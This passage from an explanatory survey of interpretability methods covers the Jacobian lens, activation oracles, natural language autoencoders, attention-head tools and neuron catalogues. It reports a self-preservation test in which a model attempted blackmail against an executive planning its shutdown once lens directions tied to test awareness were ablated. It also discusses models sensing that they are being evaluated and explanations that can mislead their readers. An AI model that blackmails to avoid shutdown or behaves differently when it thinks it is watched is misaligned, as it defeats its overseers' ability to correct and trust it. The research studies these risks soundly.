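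This becomes computationally demanding in large models because the number of entries in A is the square of the vector's length. In GPT-2 small, each layer's map has 590,592 numbers. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced the count to about a sixth by restricting how far A can depart from the identity matrix. With this and a training objective that needs less computation, they trained 482 lenses for a model with 70 billion parameters. Early layers remained the hardest to fit, even with the full matrix.

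A larger problem is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before giving its colour. On a depth scale from 0 to 100, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, while the paper's own lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer from early clues, which pushed the intermediate step, "Mars", down the ranking.

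They also found that, in roughly the first third of the model, the matrix A did almost nothing. In those layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. An early readout that looks sensible may therefore contain hardly any information about the prompt. The tuned lens is still the best of the three at predicting the model's output from a given layer, which helps to find the layer where an answer becomes predictable.

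### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the learned map with a measurement of how hidden states affect the output. Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, the shift is nearly proportional to it:

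change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the effect of one coordinate of the hidden state on one coordinate of the final vector. The matrix varies from prompt to prompt because the same information can have different uses in different contexts. To find out what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say, Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts, all source positions, and all current and later target positions:

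J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix before the usual final steps:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U LN(J_ℓ h))

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the difference from the logit lens. Suppose that, at the final layer, the first coordinate is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "been". At a middle layer, h = (0.3, 2.0). Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens gives "spider" 0.3 and "been" 2.0. But suppose later layers mostly move the second coordinate into the first, so that J has the rows (0.2, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.1). Then:

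J h = (0.2 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 2.0, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.0) = (2.06, 0.47)

The J-lens ranks "spider" first. *J-Space* reports that on the real Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before "spider" appeared in the logit lens.

Averaging over later positions is important because models often retrieve information before they need it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), written by outside experts at Anthropic's invitation. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan". A lens based only on the next token can easily miss this, because "basketball" is unlikely to be the word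 right after "Jordan". Nanda notes that, in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They counted how often each lens ranked that word near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and almost never recovered the word on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

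### Swaps, injections and ablations with the J-lens

Each vocabulary token has a J-lens vector, a row of W_U J_ℓ, which is the direction that disposes the model to say that token. Researchers can use these vectors to change a hidden state as well as to read it. To swap "spider" for "ant", they calculate how much of each vector the hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts. If the hidden state contains 4.0 of the "spider" vector and 0.5 of the "ant" vector, the swap subtracts 3.5 times the "spider" vector and adds 3.5 times the "ant" vector, leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged.

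This swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Over 50 two-step prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, swaps produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap could be changing the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests the model was using "spider" before it computed "8".

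Another control tested whether J-lens directions matter more than other directions that represent the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues derived a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states from relevant prompts and subtracting a baseline. They then approximated each vector as a sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors, with no negative amounts. They call the set of all such sums the J-space and the approximation the vector's J-space part; the rest of the vector is the remainder. They ran swaps with each part separately, then repeated the remainder swaps while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values in every layer.

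| Swap | Asked to name a chosen item: replacement in top 5 | Two-step question: matching answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step test. The J-lens is built from effects on output tokens, so it is not very surprising that such a small part controls what the model names. The two-step result is stronger evidence because the model never has to say the intermediate word.

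Swaps worked less well when one concept served several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the capital, language and continent, but only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Failures were more common when the original concept was weak in the lens.

Other swaps affected some uses of a fact but not others. Given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in that language, Sonnet 4.5 named García Márquez. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens for both tasks, so a concept's appearance in a readout does not establish that the model is using it for the current task.

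In the injection experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that a researcher might have placed a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. They added one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials, and did so only when the report was due. Injecting the remainder of a concept vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

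For a broader ablation, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They spared the directions for the intact model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. On translation and sonnet writing, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

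A narrower ablation used a test in which an AI assistant discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without the ablation, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5, and the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. With a set of J-lens directions for such words removed, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Nanda warns that vocabulary may partly explain this change. If the ablation makes the model less likely to write "test", its later text will differ, whatever it had represented beforehand.

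### Replications and limits of the lenses

Nanda and two colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 prompts to calculate the averages. The results for multilingual tests and typing-error detection replicated. Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to experimental error or a less capable model.

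On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda thinks this happened because the facts were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related in the model that replacing one partly replaces the other. Anthropic's depth comparison is evidence against this explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but anyone using swaps on another model would need to repeat that control.

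Even so, Nanda finds the overall evidence for a shared store of intermediate results convincing. He expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives and omissions. He also thinks it needs few resources, since as few as ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses in Anthropic's tests. The J-lens may be less suitable for smaller models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

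Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that several of the corresponding tokens may describe the same thing, so the number of separate ideas is probably smaller. Later experiments with word lists supported this. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read appeared in the lens at once.

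All three lenses can only display single tokens. On the blackmail test, the J-lens showed the fragment "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of "blackmail". It also doesn't show how words relate to each other, so a readout containing "executive", "threat" and "assistant" doesn't indicate who is threatening whom.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. Their template lens has a vector for each of about 12,700 words, based on the average hidden state just before the word would appear. Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping only the first token could not do this. The template lens sometimes shows the answer early, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens instead uses a model trained to write short phrases. On the blackmail test, it produced "expose his affair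 and". It requires fine-tuning two additional models.

Some information may have no connection to the vocabulary, in which case someone using only the J-lens would miss it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) copied hidden states between runs in a range of layers, which reduced a measure of the model's acceptance from 0.467 to 0. Copying only the part made of J-lens vectors left the measure between 0.450 and 0.467, whether the researchers used 5 vectors or 200. Copying everything else reproduced the full effect, and copying the 25 most active features from a sparse autoencoder produced 75% of it.

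### Methods that answer in sentences

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to describe a hidden state. For example, a researcher takes the hidden state at "to" in the IOI prompt and writes a second prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →". As the model processes the second prompt, the researcher replaces the hidden state at "x" with the one from the IOI prompt. If the model continues with "Mary", the copied vector probably contained the name. The second prompt could also ask for a description instead of a single word. Patchscopes needs no training, but the answer depends partly on the wording of the second prompt.

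Activation oracles are trained for this task. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes how they work. Developers fine-tune a copy of the inspected model to answer questions about an activation. The question contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer, the software adds the activation h to the vector r at that position, scaled to the same length:

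r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

The training data has three parts. The first, from the LatentQA dataset, consists of questions about a system prompt that the oracle can't see. The second consists of yes/no classification questions. In the third, the oracle has to give the words before or after the position the activation came from.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports a test on models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle had to recover the word from activations alone, although it had not been trained on this game. In all four tests that had comparable earlier methods, the best oracles matched or beat the methods that use a model's internals. In three of the tests, they beat every other method.

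A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. It consists of two copies of the inspected model. One, the verbaliser, writes a short explanation z of an activation h. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to recreate the activation. After a first round of training on explanations written by another language model, developers train the pair to reduce

1 − cos(reconstruction from z, h)

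where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The idea is that an explanation can only support a good reconstruction if it contains information about the activation.

The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how Anthropic used NLAs in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It reports that explanations mentioned awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of these, the model's own text never mentioned it. The rate on ordinary conversations was 4%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of test awareness. The rate also changed as expected when researchers made scenarios more realistic or steered the model's awareness, which is better evidence that the explanations reflected something real.

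Another approach is to train a model on explanations from other interpretability methods. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their features represent, how patching an activation would change the output, and which input words affected an answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. A model generally explained itself better than another model could, even a more capable one. But the training answers came from dictionaries, patching and attribution, so the models can also learn those methods' errors.

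### Guesses and inventions

A model that describes activations, or oracle, can give the right answer without reading anything specific from the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* explains one way this can happen, called text inversion. The oracle works out roughly what the surrounding text was and answers from that, as any model given the text could. For example, if the prompt mentions webs and legs, an oracle could recover that topic and infer "spider", even if the inspected model had not yet done so.

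*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model used to describe another model's activations could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the other model's internals. In controlled tests, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model rather than the inspected one. A fair test therefore needs a baseline that receives only the input text, and a question that can't be answered from that text alone.

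*Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies vagueness as another problem, since an answer that is too general can't be proved wrong. It also found that the LatentQA training data was low quality and replaced it.

NLAs have a different weakness, which is that an explanation can help reconstruction, and so raise the score, without being true. Denamganaï proves a general version of this. If a verbaliser consistently swapped the words "refuse" and "comply", and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but a human reader would be told the opposite of the truth. He also cites an experiment in which developers started an NLA off with implausible explanations. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as the standard version, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

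*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested 1,517 claims from a publicly released NLA by changing details and measuring the effect on reconstruction. The score depended on the general gist of an explanation and little on its exact wording. In 316 cases where the NLA had stated a false value, the true value was usually hard to find in the activation too. The model's own readout ranked it among the top 50 tokens only 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA read, and 17 times as often at layer 27. Some of these errors may therefore occur because the NLA reads too early a layer and the verbaliser invents the missing value.

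*AI Safety at the Frontier* similarly advises trusting themes that recur across explanations more than specific details. However, NLAs are improving. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) trained NLAs to use activations from several layers and positions, and their explanations contained fewer false claims. Longer training improved some abilities but left others unchanged or made them worse.

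### Comparing the readers

Methods that produce a list of tokens are hard to compare with methods that produce prose. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used three of Anthropic's prompt sets to test a method that generates text to match an activation. To compare it with the J-lens, the researchers first had to get the lens's tokens summarised in prose. A poor summary could lower the lens's score even if the right word was in the list.

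WorkspaceBench tests whether readers can recover the intermediate results of a model's computation. It found that almost every NLA explanation included a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, and its developers had "low confidence" in the claims they could not check. Denamganaï, who quotes this finding, points out that an explanation with false details might still help someone choose between two accounts of what a model is doing, and he designed a test of this.

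For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote a true description and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model then ranked the descriptions using only one source of evidence, such as an NLA explanation. Its score was the chance that it would place the true description above a false one. Some true descriptions are easy to spot without evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the ranking with evidence from the wrong conversation and calculated how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right evidence closed:

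gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) ÷ (1 − score with wrong evidence)

With NLA explanations, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. The gain was 19% for the activation oracle and at most 7% for the logit lens. Reading the conversation itself gave 99.7%. On a second model, Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's gain was about 25%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, scoring 0.857. They captured the subject but lost most of the details.

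Anyone who has the conversation can read it, so a more useful test is whether a method can detect something the text doesn't reveal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker of evaluation awareness, and tested whether the marker could be predicted from activations just before the response. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A J-lens readout taken from Anthropic's work had a median score of 0.531 over four benchmarks, while one based on a longer word list reached 0.717. With the longer list, the score ranged from 0.821 on ordinary conversations to 0.516 on a benchmark called Triggers. The activation oracle scored 0.562 on the ordinary conversations. The choice of words to look for therefore mattered more than one might expect for a method that uses no labels.

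Denamganaï tested whether readers could reveal the reason for an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the model chose the hinted answer only because of the hint, and sometimes it would have chosen that answer anyway. These conversations look alike, and distinguishing them requires a separate run without the hint. Someone who knew the correct answers could score well by blaming the hint for every mistake, so Denamganaï also calculated scores using only questions with wrong hints.

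A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and their gain was at most 8%. The logit lens and the activation oracle also recovered little of this information.

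## Recording what heads and neurons respond to and write

Researchers record individual heads and neurons over many texts to find which ones might bring a name such as "Mary" into a prediction. For each head or neuron, they collect the inputs on which it is most active and examine the vector it adds to the residual stream.

### Attention patterns

Written out, the attention score from section 1 for the query at position i and the key at position j is as follows, where d is the number of entries in each vector:

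s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Softmax then gives the weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

The grid of weights is called the head's attention pattern. The example below shows an invented head's pattern for the text "Mary thanked John", preceded by a start token, a marker that many models place before every text. At "John", the scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 24.8, gives the bottom row.

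| Reading position | start token | "Mary" | "thanked" | "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 1.00 | | | |
| "Mary" | 0.88 | 0.12 | | |
| "thanked" | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | |
| "John" | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each row shows how one position divides its attention. The upper right is empty because a position can't attend to later ones. At "thanked", the head attends mostly to "Mary". The head might connect verbs with their subjects or just look one token back, and this sentence fits both explanations.

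A weight also doesn't show how much the head adds to the stream from a position. The head adds α_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) is the value vector at position j after multiplication by the head's output matrix. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of this product. Suppose f(x_j) has length 0.1 for the start token, 4 for "Mary" and 1 for each of the other two tokens. At "John", the contributions then have lengths of 0.08 for the start token, 0.44 for "Mary" and 0.04 for each of the others. "Mary" contributes more than five times as much as the start token, with about a seventh of its weight. According to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real models, where frequent tokens often get high weights but have short vectors.

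Even the vector's length doesn't show what the vector contains. It could carry the name "Mary", the name's place in the sentence, or something that an earlier head copied to that position. Later layers might also not use it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers came to rely on altering heads, not just visualising their attention, to establish causal relationships.

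In real models, a large share of attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token sometimes receives 20–50% of the total. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. If that token's transformed vector is short, the head then adds almost nothing.

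The sink develops early in the model. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that attention to the first token was low at first and rose sharply around layer 2, as did the length of that token's hidden state. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) removed the start token and still found a sink within two layers, so that token isn't essential. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) attributes the sink to the first token being able to attend only to itself. Its attention output is a single value vector, while every other position gets a mixture, which makes the first position stand out.

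In the grid above, the head may have been mostly idle at "John", though the weights could be read as showing that it mainly carries information there from the start token. Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest hides that possibility and raises the weight on "Mary" in the bottom row from 0.11 to 0.58. It may also discard something useful, because *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

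### HeadVis

HeadVis is a tool for finding out what a head does across ordinary text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used it on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5 in *HeadVis* (2026). The tool opens with a scatter plot of heads. Users choose what the axes and colours represent, such as the head's layer or one of several scores. Heads at the extremes are often worth examining. According to the page for Anthropic's *headvis*, the released version's scores include how much a head attends to the previous token and the entropy of its attention, which is higher when the weights are more spread out.

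The induction score identifies induction heads, which help a model repeat sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head attends from the second "A" to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely as the next token. The score is the head's average attention weight on pairs of positions that fit this pattern exactly.

The user chooses a head and sees passages in which it attended most strongly. Hovering over a token shows which tokens the head attended to from that position. A second view takes the query, key and output vectors for token pairs where the head's output was large, and projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA). Separate clusters suggest that the head has separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues use this view to generate hypotheses rather than test them, because large differences in the projection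 may have no effect on attention.

A third view explains a single attention score through features, using a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Since the score multiplies a query by a key, rewriting both hidden states with a feature dictionary turns it into a sum over pairs of features, apart from whatever the dictionary fails to capture:

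score = Σ a_i b_j w_ij

Here a_i is the strength of feature i at the reading position, b_j is the strength of feature j at the position it attends to, and w_ij is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. For example, if a_i is 2.0, b_j is 3.0 and w_ij is 0.5, the pair adds 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.5 = 3.0 to the score. In HeadVis, this breakdown of the score is QK (query and key) attribution. OV (output and value) attribution breaks down what the head writes in a similar way.

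Luger and colleagues applied these views to a head that responds to rhyme. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream" earlier in the poem. The poem had no earlier "gleam", so this was not literal induction. The main feature pair matched an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break following an "ee" sound. The head then raised the score of a line break, just as a literal induction head would copy a token. The induction score doesn't detect this kind of matching because it only compares tokens.

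Two other heads, known from earlier studies of narrow tasks, did more on ordinary text than those studies had suggested. The first helps calculate line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also attends between the pieces of a split word, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the pieces of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a range that neither the passages nor the attributions had revealed.

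Earlier work had described the second head as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top passages contained such a question. The head's vectors formed one continuous cloud. In the examples that Luger and colleagues checked, the head matched a feature for "about to produce this kind of content" with one marking the relevant content, then copied that content. The features differed between quizzes, sentiment labels and dialogues and were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general behaviour, but they aren't sure, partly because they have no description precise enough to check against every example.

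A fourth head shows why token labels can mislead. It tends to attend from a country to places outside that country. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country's token to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. Luger and colleagues traced this to the head's weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head turns them into queries and keys and the researchers subtract the averages, their similarity is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for the country and cities elsewhere.

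In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87. The passage was about Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Someone reading only the tokens would have had no reason to connect "a" with Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, and the median weight with the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results fit the proposed rule, but the weight for "Ivory Coast" was much higher than for most of its replacements.

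These experiments measure how changing the text affects the head's attention, but they don't test whether the model's answer depends on the head. The feature analyses also treat one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The open-source release omits some functions that Luger and colleagues relied on, including typing in a custom sentence.

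### Neuron catalogues

A neuron is simpler to record than a head because it has one activation per token and always writes along the same direction. A catalogue entry may contain three things:

- Passages where the neuron was most active in a large collection of text.
- A short description of those passages by a language model.
- The output vector, the fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream, translated into words by a lens.

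The first two concern what the neuron responds to, and the third what it writes. For instance, a neuron that responds to opening quotation marks might raise the scores of words that begin a greeting.

The sign of the activation matters. Many current models use a gated version of the MLP neuron from section 1, which multiplies two readings of the hidden state h:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

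contribution = activation × w

Here g, u and w are fixed vectors, with w as the output vector. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. If the gate gives 2.0 and the second factor is −1.5, the activation is −3.0 and the neuron adds −3.0w to the stream, pushing it away from whatever w represents. A list of the highest positive activations would omit this case.

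Understanding neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct requires both halves of the entry, what the neuron responds to and what it writes. It adds "John" when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem to mix software with scripture, but it writes the same name in both cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who report the neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it writes "John" by adding −w.

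### The dispute over whether neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recounts two discouraging results from 2023 about interpreting neurons. Anthropic had a rater score neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median was 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to learned feature dictionaries instead, including sparse autoencoders.

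Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, revisited three objections to neurons in November 2026. The first is that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. They read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The count may leave out meanings that no vocabulary token expresses. It also measures something different from the 2023 ratings, which concerned the neuron's inputs.

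Another objection is that the same direction means different things in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

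Two weeks earlier, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts on each pass and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. A neuron's weak activations tend to look the least coherent, so this result suggests that a description of the neuron can leave many of them out.

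They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Automated research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model given the description judged whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
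- A language model predicted the activation token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron, when the neuron was strongly active.
- The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy to pass, because even a vague description such as "American geography" would rule out most random passages. The replacement test is harder because it requires the right values at the right tokens and measures their effect on the model.

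In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons starting to respond to related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of everything it responds to would look like an odd mixture, though each step makes sense. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is regarded as a single thing.

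Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The 7.8% of neurons kept in Goodfire's model excludes an expert that processes every token and was left intact. Including that expert's neurons raises the share to about 18%, though the model needs only 12% when all the neurons are ranked together.

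Measurements of how selective neurons are may also be misleading in mixture-of-experts models, where each expert receives only the tokens that the model sends to it. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Some of the measured selectivity may therefore come from the sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

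These results are compatible. Every neuron could have one clear role while a single prediction still depended on 286,000 of them, in which case a catalogue of neuron roles would not be enough to understand the prediction. The number may be much smaller for specific behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

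A model could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read neurons one by one but would still need lenses, probes or dictionaries for the residual stream.

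A catalogue also depends on the texts used to build it. A neuron's top passages in news may differ from those in computer code, and a rare behaviour may appear in neither. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about Goodfire's results. One original reason for looking inside models was to anticipate what they do in unexpected situations, and a catalogue might contain no examples of these.

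### Contrasts borrowed from brain science

Researchers build catalogues by starting with a component and looking for what activates it. With contrast methods, like the brain-scan comparisons in section 1, they start with an ability and look for components that respond to it. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes how brain researchers do this for language, comparing reading sentences with reading lists of nonsense words of matching length. The nonsense lists are meant to cancel out everything the two tasks share, such as looking at letters.

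In a model, researchers run target and control texts and record each unit, meaning one number in an activation vector. Welch's t-test then compares the two averages with the variation within each group:

t = (mean_target − mean_control) / √(s²_target / n_target + s²_control / n_control)

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of texts. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on 100 target texts and 0.9 on 100 control texts, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both groups. Then t = 0.3 / 0.141, or about 2.1. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance.

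But in a model with 100,000 units, about 5,000 would pass even if none of them distinguished the two sets. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0000005, which requires a t of about 5. Other corrections limit the expected share of false positives among the units that pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that an analysis can find significant results in an untrained model if it doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses. The 2025 version used BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A correction removes this result, but it doesn't remove effects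 that are well above chance and equally present in a random network, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model.

A statistically significant difference can also be tiny. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports similar t-values for a language contrast (28.1) and a contrast about other people's beliefs (25.4), but its measure of selectivity was 1.39 for language and only 0.15 for beliefs.

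### A contrast study of reasoning about other minds

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used contrasts to test whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony). Accuracy on the two was correlated across 48 models (r = 0.68), but that could simply be because better models are better at both.

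The four sets of target and control texts were based on material from brain-scanning studies. A language model wrote 100 new examples for each condition, 1,400 in total. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money he ends up with. Both questions use the same story, so a difference in activity can't come from the story's vocabulary. Other sets used different stories for the two conditions and controlled less tightly for vocabulary.

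The analysis covered 20 models and went as follows:

1. They ran each text and recorded the output of every layer at the last token before the answer. The units were coordinates of these vectors, not MLP neurons.
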